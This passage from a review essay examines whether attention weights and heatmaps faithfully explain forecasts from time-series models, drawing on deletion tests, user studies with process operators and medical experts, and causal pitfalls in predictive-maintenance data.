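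In a harder test, Nguyen and colleagues trained a second LSTM from a different random starting point and compared its maps with those of the first for the same engines. The correlation was 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. As with the retrained text models, the explanation can change noticeably while the forecast stays about the same.

A map can be faithful even when seed agreement is low, because two equally accurate networks can rely on different sensors. But an engineer usually wants to learn about the engine rather than one particular network, and for that purpose disagreement between copies is a problem. Nguyen and colleagues give no figure for attention, so it is unknown how much attention maps change when a network is retrained on this data.

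### The brightest hour and the peak hour

Deletion tests measure whether the marked inputs matter at all. Akamatsu and Yamanaka instead tested one way of reading a heatmap, using a model that forecasts Panama's electricity demand for the next 24 hours.

The model compresses the previous 168 hours of demand into one summary vector. It also receives a vector for each of the next 24 hours, containing the weather at three locations and calendar information such as holidays. The summary vector provides the query and the 24 hourly vectors provide the keys and values, so each of those 24 hours gets one attention weight. If 3 p.m. has the largest weight, a grid operator might naturally conclude that the model predicts peak demand at that hour.

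Akamatsu and Yamanaka compared the forecast's peak hour and the hour with the highest attention weight with the actual peak hour on each of the 31 days of January 2019. The forecast peaked at the right hour on 16 days, and its median error over the month was 0 hours. The hour with the highest attention weight was never right, and its median error was 5 hours. The forecast's peak was closer to the actual peak on 27 days, and the attention peak was closer on two.

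The highest point of a nearly flat profile can arise by chance, so they also added up the weights in the three hours centred on each peak. Equal weights would put 12.5% of the total in each three-hour span. The attention weights put 1.11 times that share, or about 14%, around the model's own predicted peak, and 1.14 times that share around the hour when demand had peaked a week earlier. So attention favoured the predicted peak no more than the previous week's peak.

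Yet the profile of attention weights kept a similar shape from day to day and responded to the weather. When Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the weather data with long-term averages, the profile became almost flat. An operator could easily take either property as a sign that the weights explain the forecast.

As with the engine heatmaps that all looked alike, the regular shape counts against that reading, because it can't explain why the peak comes at two o'clock today and at seven tomorrow. The response to weather shows only that the inputs affect the weights. Explaining the peak would also require evidence that the weights affect when the forecast peaks. Akamatsu and Yamanaka report how the weights changed when the weather data was averaged out, but not whether the predicted peak moved.

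The network's structure is another reason to doubt the operator's reading. The network combines the 24 weighted vectors into one, and the later layers compute all 24 hourly forecasts from it. The weight on three o'clock therefore affects the forecast for every hour and has no special connection to demand at three. A hot morning might matter most for a peak in the late afternoon. The timing of the peak may also come mostly from the demand history, which does not pass through these weights. Copying last week's peak hour gave the same median error as the model and matched the exact hour equally often.

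An expert could make the same mistake with a machine. Suppose the compressor's predictor also received the planned load for the coming week, and the display showed the highest weight on Thursday. Thursday's load might matter because it wears down a part that fails on Saturday, so the highest weight would not identify the day of the predicted failure.

The study covers only one month, one data set and one unusual architecture. The 31 days are also not independent, because each forecast uses a week of history and consecutive days share six sevenths of it. The result also varied when Akamatsu and Yamanaka trained the model three times and compared the copies on 30 days. The attention peak had a median error of 4.5 hours in the first copy, 6 in the second and only 1 in the third. A developer who trained only the third copy might have concluded that attention marks the demand peak. Even in that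 copy, the attention peak was exactly right on only five days, compared with 20 for the forecast. A close match would not have proved much, because demand tends to peak at similar hours, and an attention profile that never changed would match well if its maximum fell at those hours.

The size of the mismatch between the attention peak and the predicted peak gave operators no useful warning of a bad forecast. Its correlation with the forecast's error was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small.

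The study rules out the claim that the hour with the highest weight marks the predicted peak. These results don't show that the model doesn't use the hours with high weights. The weather in those hours may well affect the forecast most.

### The case in favour

The best recent evidence for attention weights as explanations on sensor-like data comes from Joshi and Hauskrecht. Their intensive-care model made much larger errors without the three variables with the highest weights. The table shows a selection of the by-variable results from their appendix, with mean squared error in thousandths.

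| Predicted variable | Error before | Error after removing top three | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 1.52 | 199.62 | 131 |
| Sodium | 1.02 | 47.92 | 47 |
| Respiratory rate | 1.71 | 60.32 | 35 |
| Creatinine | 2.02 | 9.06 | 4.5 |
| Lactate | 4.66 | 8.58 | 1.8 |
| Troponin I | 63.79 | 75.94 | 1.2 |

The error rose for all 20 variables in the appendix, so the overall result does not depend on a few unusual ones. The 95% confidence interval for the average increase was 0.0415 to 0.0420. Unlike the jet-engine model, this one has a separate weight for each variable, so its attention weights can at least indicate a particular measurement.

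However, the increase is suspiciously large. The model's normal error on this data is about 0.0023, and removing the three variables made it roughly 19 times as large. The resulting error is four times that of the worst of the 13 competing models that Joshi and Hauskrecht trained on the same data. Losing three useful variables should not by itself make the model do so badly, especially as it still adds its corrections to the patient's latest reading.

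Rescaling the remaining weights is a likely cause. In one example, a creatinine forecast, the top three variables have 91% of the weight. When they are removed, the remaining weights must be multiplied by 11 to add up to one again. The later layers then receive a kind of mixture they probably never received in training, and their output may be wrong for that reason alone. The extra error therefore reflects both the lost information and the rescaling, and the test cannot separate the two.

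The formula for the weights also does not use the patient's readings, which enter only as values after the network has computed the weights. The query depends only on which variable the model is predicting, and the keys depend only on how long ago each variable was measured and whether it was measured at all. Two patients whose tests took place at the same times therefore get identical weights, even if one has healthy results and the other is close to death.

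For the patient with high lactate, bicarbonate had the highest weight. Joshi and Hauskrecht connect this with the body's acid-base balance, which makes physiological sense. However, the weight would have been the same if the bicarbonate reading had been normal. A doctor can learn from it that bicarbonate measurements of that age are generally useful for predicting lactate, but not whether this patient's bicarbonate was a warning sign. In a similar model of a compressor, a high weight on oil pressure would not mean that the oil pressure was abnormal.

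Another study of hospital data gives stronger support for attention-based explanations, though not for raw weights. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that multiplies attention weights by gradients and combines the results across the network. They used it on models that predict death, length of stay and a complication of diabetes. In deletion tests on six combinations of model and task, it beat a random ranking in all six and Integrated Gradients in four, and it ran about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients. It did poorly only on a Transformer that had less than half the accuracy of the other models on that task.

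Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to each part of the attention calculation, which the weights alone do not show. The result is a good reason to compute an explanation from attention weights instead of displaying them directly. Fan and colleagues did not test the raw weights, so their praise in the abstract for attention "when leveraged properly" does not apply to a display like the compressor's timeline. They also found that LIME, a well-known alternative, did worse than a random ranking in three of nine cases.

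### Inputs that no machine produces

In any deletion test, the altered input may not resemble anything the model has processed before. Suppose a tester sets the compressor's oil pressure to zero on day 13 and leaves the motor speed and temperatures as they were. No compressor runs normally without oil pressure. The model might predict a failure because of the zero, or it might produce a nearly arbitrary number because its training data contained nothing similar. The forecast changes in both cases, even if the original reading played no part in the original forecast. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls this a critical flaw of the methods that now dominate the field.

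The zeros in the jet-engine study are more realistic than this, because Nguyen and colleagues had rescaled each sensor so that zero is its average in the training data. But an engine with readings that show wear on some sensors and average readings on others is still unlike a real one. In the subsets with six operating conditions, the overall average may not match any of the conditions, which may partly explain why occlusion moved the forecast by as much as 61 cycles there.

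Deletion can also fail in the opposite way, leaving the forecast unchanged even though the map is right. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found this on several standard data sets, including recordings of engine noise. They deleted points from most to least important, then in reverse order, and scored each map by the average difference in predicted probability between the two orders. When they replaced deleted points with zeros, occlusion maps on one engine-noise data set scored 0.205 on average, with about 0.41 for one class and almost zero for the other.

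Baer and colleagues suspect that the network associates the replacement value with one of the classes. If zeros look like class A to the network, zeroing any part of a class A recording can't move the prediction away from class A. In a failure predictor, average readings probably look healthy. Deletion tests might then work well for alarms but make every heatmap of a healthy machine look unfaithful.

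A follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), used artificial series with a known informative section to compare each heatmap's deletion score with how well the heatmap located that section. The correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. Location scores were higher for one class on seven of the eight data sets, while deletion scores were higher for the other class on six. A good deletion score is therefore weak evidence that a heatmap has found the informative part of the data. These results don't prove that deletion gives the wrong answer, because a network may detect a jump in the signal by its edges alone, and a heatmap that marks only the edges would be faithful but score badly on location.

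Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem. The easiest is to add a control, such as also deleting random or low-ranked cells and counting only the difference in effect. If both kinds of deletion produce equally strange inputs, the effect of the strangeness cancels out. Li and colleagues and Baer and colleagues both used such a control, but Baer and colleagues' results show that it does not remove the difference between classes.

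More realistic replacement values also help. Ismail and colleagues drew theirs from the process that generated the background noise, which they could do only because they had created the data. For a real machine, someone has to decide what a plausible reading would have been, and the test result depends partly on that decision.

Another solution, which takes more computation, is to retrain the network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove and retrain, or ROAR, which deletes the top-ranked inputs from both the training and test data, trains a new network, and measures how much accuracy has fallen. The new network is used to the gaps because its training data had them too. In a demonstration with 16 variables, of which only four were informative, deleting variables in the order of a ranking that wrongly put those four last did not reduce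 accuracy until three quarters of the variables were gone.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness but notes that it has been limited to small experiments because it requires so much computation. The original study trained five networks for every combination of method and amount of deletion. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) points out that ROAR measures the performance of the retrained network's parameters, not the original ones. If the retrained network is less accurate, the deleted readings contained information that was hard to replace, but this does not show whether the predictor in the control room used that information. With as few failures as the storage data had, the retrained network's accuracy would also vary a lot by chance.

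Training can also prepare a model for gaps. Baer and colleagues describe work by Turbé and colleagues, who corrupted some of the inputs during training so that corrupted inputs at test time would resemble the training data. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) builds on the same measures and adds that an average over a data set can hide large differences between samples, which matter to an engineer looking at one machine.

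*F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model on randomly masked inputs before testing it. On boiler data, the new test could distinguish between different explanations of an LSTM, but plain deletion and ROAR could not. On two text data sets, plain deletion gave almost the same results as the more careful versions. The objection therefore seems to matter more for machine data than for the language tasks where the debate about attention began.

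Strange inputs tend to make a forecast move more, so they are a reason to discount large effects, such as the 36 cycles for Integrated Gradients or the nineteenfold error in the intensive-care model. They are less likely to explain a small effect like the 13 cycles for attention. The class problem could in principle produce a small effect if a window full of average readings gave roughly the same forecast as the engine's real data. But the forecast was off by 39 cycles when Nguyen and colleagues kept only the top fifth of the attention map and set everything else to the average.

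## How do operators and other non-specialists read the weights?

We need tests with people to find out whether they learn anything from a heatmap, because deletion tests cannot show this. Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the test closest to the compressor engineer's situation, reported in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*. They gave 14 control-room operators in copper mining and pulp production a dashboard with forecasts of the operators' own process and several kinds of explanation.

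The mining operators ran flotation, which separates copper minerals from ground ore, and the model forecast the copper concentration. The pulp operators ran delignification, which removes lignin from wood, and the model forecast the Kappa number, a measure of the remaining lignin. Although these are not failure predictions, the operators, like the compressor engineer, have to decide whether to intervene in a process they know well.

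The model was a Temporal Fusion Transformer, as Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) explain in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a companion paper about the same operators. This type of network computes softmax weights for sensors as well as for time steps. The sensor weights are therefore attention weights too, although the dashboard presented them as "feature importance". It had four views:

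- a graph of the forecast, with the recent history of the process
- a display of how often the key variable fell within each of several intervals, as a guide to precision
- a matrix of the sensor weights
- a graph of any sensor the operator selected, with attention scores for individual time steps

The sessions took place outside the control room because of safety rules. Each operator sat at a separate screen with two facilitators, who revealed one view at a time and asked the operator to think aloud about it. The facilitators did not explain the views first, because that could have hidden misunderstandings.

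The operator then did a forward simulation, a test in which a person predicts the model's output from the explanation alone. The facilitators covered a new forecast with a sheet of paper but left the explanations visible. The operator pointed to where they expected the hidden line to go and said how many units it would rise or fall.

Only two of seven operators in delignification and two of six in flotation used the sensor weights and attention scores to make this prediction. The others read the sensors they normally rely on and judged where the process was heading. (These group sizes do not match the paper's list of participants, which has eight operators from mining and six from pulp production. The numbers would fit if the two labels had changed places and one mining operator were missing, but that is a guess.)

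### Predicting the model or predicting the process

The operators who ignored the weights were predicting the process, as they normally do in their job. This makes forward simulation hard to interpret when the participants are experts, because a good operator and a good model will often make the same prediction independently.

Suppose a model forecasts the direction of the process correctly nine times in ten, and an operator who ignores every explanation is right eight times in ten. If their errors are unrelated, the operator's predictions match the model's 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. A researcher could easily attribute that agreement to the explanations. If the researcher selects the hidden forecasts so that half are wrong, the agreement drops to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%, which is no better than guessing, and the operator would have to know something about the model to score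 higher.

Brorsson and colleagues recommend balancing the forecasts in this way in future tests. They don't report how close their operators' predictions came to the hidden forecasts, so their result concerns what the operators looked at, not how well they understood the model. *XForecast* (2024) uses another safeguard, in which people draw the forecast for a series first without an explanation and then with a written one. The improvement between the two drawings better measures what the explanation contributed, although people could do better on a second attempt anyway.

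The four operators who used the weights had shown a better understanding of them while thinking aloud. The rest may have fallen back on familiar strategies because they did not understand the display or because they trusted their own reading of the sensors more, but the test does not show which.

The flotation operators also struggled to find the information they wanted, and it took several follow-up questions to establish that the dashboard lacked sensors they normally consult. A weight display ranks only the inputs the model receives, so a compressor engineer who sees no mark for motor current might conclude that the current was normal, when the model may never have received that reading.

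The sensor weights did have one practical use. Operators used the matrix to choose which sensors to examine first, and then looked at the readings themselves. This is fairly safe because the operator still checks the data, though a poor ranking could waste time or distract the operator from the sensor that matters. Brorsson and colleagues found the attention scores for individual sensors and time steps mostly redundant, because the matrix already contained the same information.

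### What the operators thought they were seeing

In the companion paper's interviews, most operators did not understand the matrix at first glance. Those who knew less about AI often took a high weight to mean that the sensor causally affected the forecast variable, which is how they normally think about their process. This confused operators at the pulp mill, where Kappa was an important input for forecasting Kappa. The current value of a slowly changing quantity is obviously useful for predicting its next value, but learning that Kappa affects Kappa doesn't help an operator who is looking for causes.

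Some operators understood the matrix but disagreed with it because they would have prioritized other sensors. Operators also found it hard to see why a sensor had received its score, even after browsing its readings and the attention scores at the important time steps. The mining model used inputs such as the day of the month, which meant nothing to people who run flotation tanks.

Some operators took the intervals in the precision display for the acceptable range of copper recovery or Kappa. The facilitators corrected this, but the operators generally still did not use the intervals to judge the explanation.

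The most serious misunderstanding was about what the model could do. It could only forecast, but most operators thought it adjusted the important variables by itself to improve the results, and a few thought it could change the chemical dosing or other settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the operators were drawing on their experience with automatic controls, which do calculate and apply doses. They warn that this belief could make operators passive. On the compressor, an engineer who believed the software was already correcting the oil pressure might wait for it to finish.

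Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators would have a better basis for judging the model if the matrix mainly showed the sensors the operators consider important. They add that this can increase trust even if those sensors do not match what the model uses internally. This accurately describes how a plausible explanation works, but it is also a reason not to design one that way, because operators would trust the display more while learning less about the model.

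The accuracy of a forecast can also affect how people judge its explanation. According to ITEA's *EXPLAIN Guidebook*, from the European research project behind these studies, operators often do not distinguish between the model and its explanation. They could therefore trust an untested heatmap because the forecasts have been accurate, or dismiss a faithful one after a few bad forecasts.

### Medical experts and highlighted words

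Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, studied attention weights for words rather than for sensors, which the operators saw. Five medical experts from different specialties each classified 200 research articles by study design, such as systematic review or randomized trial. A Transformer proposed a category and a probability for each article. The interface highlighted words in the abstract according to their attention weights, which the researchers took from the last layer and averaged over its heads.

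The model was very accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.97. After each article, the experts rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how helpful the probability and the highlighted words had been. The probability scored above 4 for every type of article, while the highlighted words scored about 3 at best and mostly closer to 2.

The format of the highlighting affected the ratings. One version gave words with more weight a darker background, another made the words themselves darker, and a third drew a bar beneath each word, with a longer bar for more weight. In the comparisons that Carvallo and colleagues report, the bars averaged 1.6 to 1.8 and the two shaded versions averaged 2.0 to 2.6, even though people usually judge lengths more precisely than shades. All three formats display the same kind of weight, so the experts were partly rating the graphic design.

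The experts also rated their workload on scales where a higher number means more demand, effort or frustration. The last column shows how well they thought they had performed.

| Display | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration | Perceived performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Shaded background | 37.2 | 42.4 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| Darker words | 49.1 | 54.3 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
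| Bars | 48.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

The shaded background required the least mental effort, but the experts felt most successful and least frustrated with plain text. Carvallo and colleagues suggest this is because the experts were used to plain text. With only five people and standard deviations of 11 to 31 points, most of these differences could easily be due to chance.

The low ratings do not show that the weights were unfaithful. The experts might have disliked even a faithful display because they can recognize a randomized trial without help. But Abnar and Zuidema found that weights from the last layer of a Transformer are a doubtful guide to individual words, so the experts may have been right to rate the display low. The rating study also does not report whether highlighting made anyone's classifications more accurate.

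The format people prefer may not be the one they understand best. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 546 people questions about charts that explained predicted house prices. The charts showed SHAP scores, which divide a prediction among the inputs, rather than attention weights. Plain bar charts worked as well as "waterfall" charts, which stack the contributions to show how they add up to the price. A third format, in which positive and negative contributions push against each other, seemed to work worse. So the medical experts may have disliked the clutter of a bar under every word rather than bars themselves.

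In the combined data from both experiments, Collaris and colleagues also found that people who reported more knowledge of AI considered the charts more informative but gave slightly fewer correct answers. The effect was small, but it is a reason not to assume that an engineer who has taken a machine learning course will read a weight display correctly.

### How correct does a heatmap have to be?

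In the studies with operators and doctors, nobody knew how faithful the displays were. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by inventing the model. They gave 200 people with university degrees a task in which general knowledge would not help.

Each participant saw curves of 200 points and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. The curves varied at random, but the researchers had added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) to each across 30 of the points. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to find the added one. The heatmap marked its location but did not show whether it was a peak or a valley. The labels came from this rule rather than an actual AI, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct heatmap should highlight.

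The researchers made less correct heatmaps by shifting the highlighted region sideways until it overlapped with only 85, 70 or 55% of the informative points. Each participant worked with heatmaps at one level of correctness, first on 20 practice curves with feedback and then on 20 test curves without it. Guessing would give 10 right answers out of 20 on average.

| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Right answers out of 20 | Participants who described the rule correctly |
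|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 13.8 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 12.5 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 10.9 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 10.5 | 2 |

Reducing correctness from 100 to 70% led to about three fewer right answers out of 20. Reducing it further to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100 and 85% was inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of three answers to a very slight gain. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70%. The lack of further decline below 70% has a simple explanation, though, since people already close to guessing have little accuracy left to lose.

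At 70% correctness, the highlighted region in these heatmaps was off by only nine points out of 200, equivalent to about 15 hours on the compressor's two-week timeline. The displacement can be much larger when a network applies attention to hidden states, because a mark on day 13 may stand for information from day 3. The comparison is loose, since compressor data includes named events that an engineer understands. But it suggests that a heatmap can look nearly right and still be useless for predicting what the model will do.

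Correct heatmaps did not help everyone either. The 51 participants with fully correct heatmaps split into one group that predicted well and another that stayed near chance. Twenty-three of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, a score that about one person in 170 would reach by guessing. With heatmaps at 70 or 55%, nobody got more than 15 right. It is unclear why so many people failed with a correct heatmap. Some seem not to have looked beyond the colours, since 23 participants across all four groups described only the highlighted areas when the researchers asked what pattern the AI used.

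Some people who predicted well could not describe the rule. Of the 23 best performers with correct heatmaps, 12 described it correctly, nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two named no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to respond to the shape under the colour without being able to put it into words, though Baer and colleagues caution that short written answers are hard to code. A maintenance engineer who can anticipate the alarms still needs to know what they depend on in order to decide which part to open, or to notice that the model relies on something irrelevant.

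Participants' own ratings revealed little about whether they understood. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With heatmaps that were 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although accuracy was barely above chance. The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmap was fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but mostly had almost no correlation with it when the heatmap was less correct. The ratings are therefore least informative when the explanation is wrong, which is when developers most need a warning.

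These heatmaps imitated feature attributions in general and did not come from attention weights. The percentage of overlap also cannot be converted into a deletion score, so there is no way to place the jet-engine model's attention maps on this scale. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the shifted heatmaps distracted people or just gave them nothing useful.

The participants had no knowledge of the process to fall back on, unlike the control-room operators, most of whom fell back on theirs immediately. An experienced engineer might notice that a mark is in an odd place, but might also stop consulting the display.

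### Reading more than the display contains

Even a perfectly faithful display leaves out information, and readers tend to fill it in themselves. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the UK, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. They read explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index. The models were simple enough for the explanations to be exactly right, so any misreading came from the reader.

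For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. They could judge one from the explanation. With a chart of feature importance, this could be the claim that glucose is the most important factor for the model. The other sounded related but went beyond the explanation, such as the claim that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk, so the right answer is "impossible to infer".

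When the importance chart gave enough information to judge a statement, 68% of participants answered correctly. Far fewer recognized when it did not. Explanations that describe a change that would alter the prediction had the best result on such statements, at 39%, and importance charts did significantly worse. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%.

People who gave the wrong answer to these unanswerable statements were also more confident than those who gave the right one. Participants who did well on statements the explanation could answer did not do significantly better on the unanswerable ones. Xuan and colleagues conclude that people most over-interpret the explanations they find easiest.

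None of these displays used attention weights, and the importance charts described a whole model rather than a single prediction. However, attention weights do not show direction either.

Experts make similar mistakes. In *Explainable predictive process monitoring*, Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight business process specialists for one to two hours each as the specialists worked with explanation plots. Four also had experience with predictive models. The plots were again not based on attention. They used SHAP scores and average outcomes, and concerned patients with fractures and customers closing bank accounts.

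One plot listed the events of a case from top to bottom in no meaningful order. Two experts took the order for a ranking by importance, and a third took it for a sequence in time. Another expert saw that the absence of rehabilitation had a score of −0.15 and wondered whether prescribing it would give +0.85. The plot did not show what score prescribing it would give, and that score does not follow from the −0.15.

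Four experts reached the right decision for the wrong reason. They had a plot of how each event's score changed as the case progressed, but they used only the last point because they assumed the latest prediction must be the most accurate. Rizzi and colleagues write that the decision was correct only by coincidence. If the explanation were evaluated by counting correct decisions, these would count as successes.

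Participants who had experience with predictive models were more careful. They repeatedly pointed out that the plots showed correlations, not causes, and one declined to recommend anything for that reason. The other four participants were more willing to act and often relied on their knowledge of the field. Most participants wanted to know what options they had, and several wanted a way to test what would happen if they changed something, but a list of scores cannot show either.

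People can also overestimate how well they understand an explanation until they are tested on it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, using SHAP explanations of loan decisions, first with 40 participants and a moderator and then with 107 people online. Non-technical users rated their own understanding lower after an examination. Psychologists call the underlying bias the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to believe you understand a complex system until you have to explain it. A vendor who only asks engineers whether a heatmap makes sense will therefore probably get an answer that is too favourable.

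### What operators ask for instead

Published tests of attention weights with maintenance staff are hard to find. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance*, a systematic review of interactive systems for maintenance decisions, describes model opacity as a significant barrier to adoption. The experience of the 14 process operators suggests that displaying the weights would not be enough to remove that barrier.

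Process operators are the nearest substitute. *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (Zhang, Methnani and colleagues) describes how ten operators, visited at two Swedish pulp and paper plants, look for causes without AI. When Kappa drifts from its target, the operators plot the related variables on one graph and look for a deviation in the last eight hours. If that fails, they look for a similar situation from weeks, months or a year earlier and check what worked then.

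The researchers built a new dashboard around this habit. It combined sensor importance with five similar past situations at the plant that had a result in the desired range. Five operators tried it and preferred the combination to either type of explanation alone. They particularly liked comparing the forecast with past data, but found it hard to judge how similar a past case was.

This study was small and measured preference. Past cases also serve a different purpose from weights. They show an operator what happened in the plant under similar conditions, which helps in choosing an action, but they contain little information about what the model used for its forecast. An operator could use them to make a good decision without knowing that the model depends on the day of the month.

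*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), a study of industrial process control, found even less interest in how the model worked. Experts consistently skipped the detailed score breakdown and went straight to the recommendation. One reviewer with no background in SHAP found the section explaining SHAP values unclear. Practitioners also preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar". The developers responded by removing the raw scores and opening each explanation with a one-sentence recommendation.

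That probably makes the system easier to use, but it also removes numbers that a specialist could have checked. A clear sentence based on an unfaithful score is harder to question than the score itself. On the compressor, "inspect the oil system first" would be quicker to read than three coloured marks, but it would be no better supported if it came from the same attention weights.

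## Does a highly weighted event cause the failure?

An engineer could learn from a perfectly faithful weight what the forecast depended on, but not whether restoring the oil pressure would save the compressor, which depends on the machine. An invented fleet of 20,000 storage devices shows how much the answers to these two questions can differ.

### An alarm with no effect

A part is worn in 10% of the devices, but nobody records the wear. An alarm for slow writes occurs in 80% of the worn devices and 5% of the sound ones. Over the next few weeks, 30% of the worn devices and 1% of the sound ones fail. Slow writes do no damage, so worn devices fail equally often with and without an alarm.

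| Devices | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn, alarm | 1,600 | 480 | 30% |
| Worn, no alarm | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Sound, alarm | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Sound, no alarm | 17,100 | 171 | 1% |
| All with an alarm | 2,500 | 489 | 19.6% |
| All without an alarm | 17,500 | 291 | 1.7% |
| Whole fleet | 20,000 | 780 | 3.9% |

Devices with an alarm fail about twelve times as often as devices without one (19.6% versus 1.7%). A predictor that receives only alarms would learn these two rates, and a high weight on the alarm would be faithful. The alarm would also pass a deletion test, because deleting it from the input would lower the forecast from 19.6% to 1.7%.

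Suppose the owner concludes that the alarms cause the failures. The owner could mute them, or give every device a larger cache so that writes never slow down. Either way, 2,000 devices still have a worn part, and 780 devices (3.9% of the total) still fail. The forecasts also get worse, because the predictor no longer receives any alarms and so forecasts a 1.7% chance of failure for every device, or about 333 failures in total. Replacing the worn parts would have reduced failures to 200.

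### How events predict failures they do not cause

In this fleet, wear causes both the alarms and the failures. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, points out that a model learned without such a hidden variable may wrongly show a direct link between the variable's two effects. The shared cause can also be outside the machine. A hot server room might slow the network ports and separately shorten the life of the disks. Port delays would then predict disk failures, but replacing the ports would not prevent them.

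An event can also be an early symptom of the failure. A drive that has begun to fail may take more than ten seconds to answer a write, which would count as a peak backend write event in Giurgiu and Schumann's data. Moving the writes to another drive would remove the event from the log but would not fix the failing drive. The high score is still useful here because the fault is close to where the event occurred. If a common cause such as the hot room had produced the event, an engineer who opened the port would find nothing wrong.

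In logs that include maintenance, an event that prevents failures can also predict them. Suppose technicians visit machines that sound wrong. Without a visit, 20% of these machines would fail, and a visit cuts that to 10%. Of the machines nobody visits, 2% fail. A predictor would correctly learn that visited machines fail five times as often as the others. An engineer who took a high weight on visits to mean that they cause failures would cancel them and double the failure rate of those machines. Trilla and Mijatovic (2024), in *Industrial-Grade Smart Troubleshooting through Causal Technical Language Processing*, allow for this in a prototype for the train maker Alstom. Their diagram of the repair records treats the repair as an effect of both the reported problem and its root cause.

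Several sensors may carry nearly the same information. If hot gas damages a compressor valve, a thermometer on the casing will predict the damage almost as well as one in the gas. The network may use either or both, and developers often train with a penalty on large parameters, which can shrink the influence of a redundant input. If the network relies on the casing thermometer, a faithful display of its attention weights will highlight the casing. Cooling the casing from outside might then greatly lower the predicted risk of failure while barely cooling the gas that damages the valve.

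### When a real cause has a low weight

The opposite mistake is to treat a low weight as proof that an event is harmless. Suppose every compressor in a fleet starts up each morning with too little oil, and these dry starts cause half of all breakdowns. The log contains a dry start for every machine every day, so the event cannot help the network distinguish machines that will fail from those that won't. Training therefore does nothing to raise its weight. The owner could discover the problem only by changing the procedure on some machines, or by comparing the fleet with one that starts differently.

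A cause can also have a low weight because its effect passes through a later event. If a leak lowers the oil pressure and the low pressure ruins the bearing, a network that receives the pressure may predict the failure just as well without using the leak, even though the engineer still has to repair the leak.

Maintenance can also hide a cause of failure. If a crew changes the filter within hours of every warning that it is clogged, machines with the warning may fail no more often than others. The network correctly learns that the warning doesn't predict failure under the current maintenance routine, and gives it a low weight. An owner who took the low weight as a reason to change filters less often would soon see more failures from clogged filters.

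Disk utilisation in the storage study may be a real example. An event occurred when utilisation exceeded 50%. The device with a failure probability of 0.23 had one such event on day 1, five on day 3 and three on day 13, with scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.02 for those days. Giurgiu and Schumann write that the model learned that these events "do not lead to critical incidents". They give the events' contribution as less than 0.01, which fits the table if they mean the score per event. They explain that the events do not accumulate from window to window because periodic clean-up jobs delete temporary files.

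This is a sensible explanation, but it cannot have come from the weights. Clean-up jobs are not among the 15 event types, so the network received no data about them. Somebody who knew how the storage systems were run supplied that part of the explanation.

Other explanations fit the low scores equally well. A half-full disk may be in no danger, and the age factor lowers the scores of the events on days 1 and 3. The choice of target may matter even more. The researchers collected incident messages that included "running out of space", the most obvious consequence of a filling disk, but they trained the network only on messages about devices or drives likely to fail soon. A network could give disk utilisation almost no weight for that reason alone. If an administrator concluded from the table that full disks are harmless and stopped the clean-up jobs, the likely result would be disks running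 out of space, which the network was never trained to predict.

### Explanations can change beliefs about causes

Some of the pulp-mill operators interpreted a high sensor weight as a causal effect, but their interviews could not establish how much of that belief came from the display. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, measured a shift in causal beliefs due to explanations in two experiments with 364 participants in total. They tested counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the prediction, but not attention weights.

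Participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise pay (an advanced degree), some are more likely to result from high pay (a penthouse apartment), and some seem irrelevant (an office plant). One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also received an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

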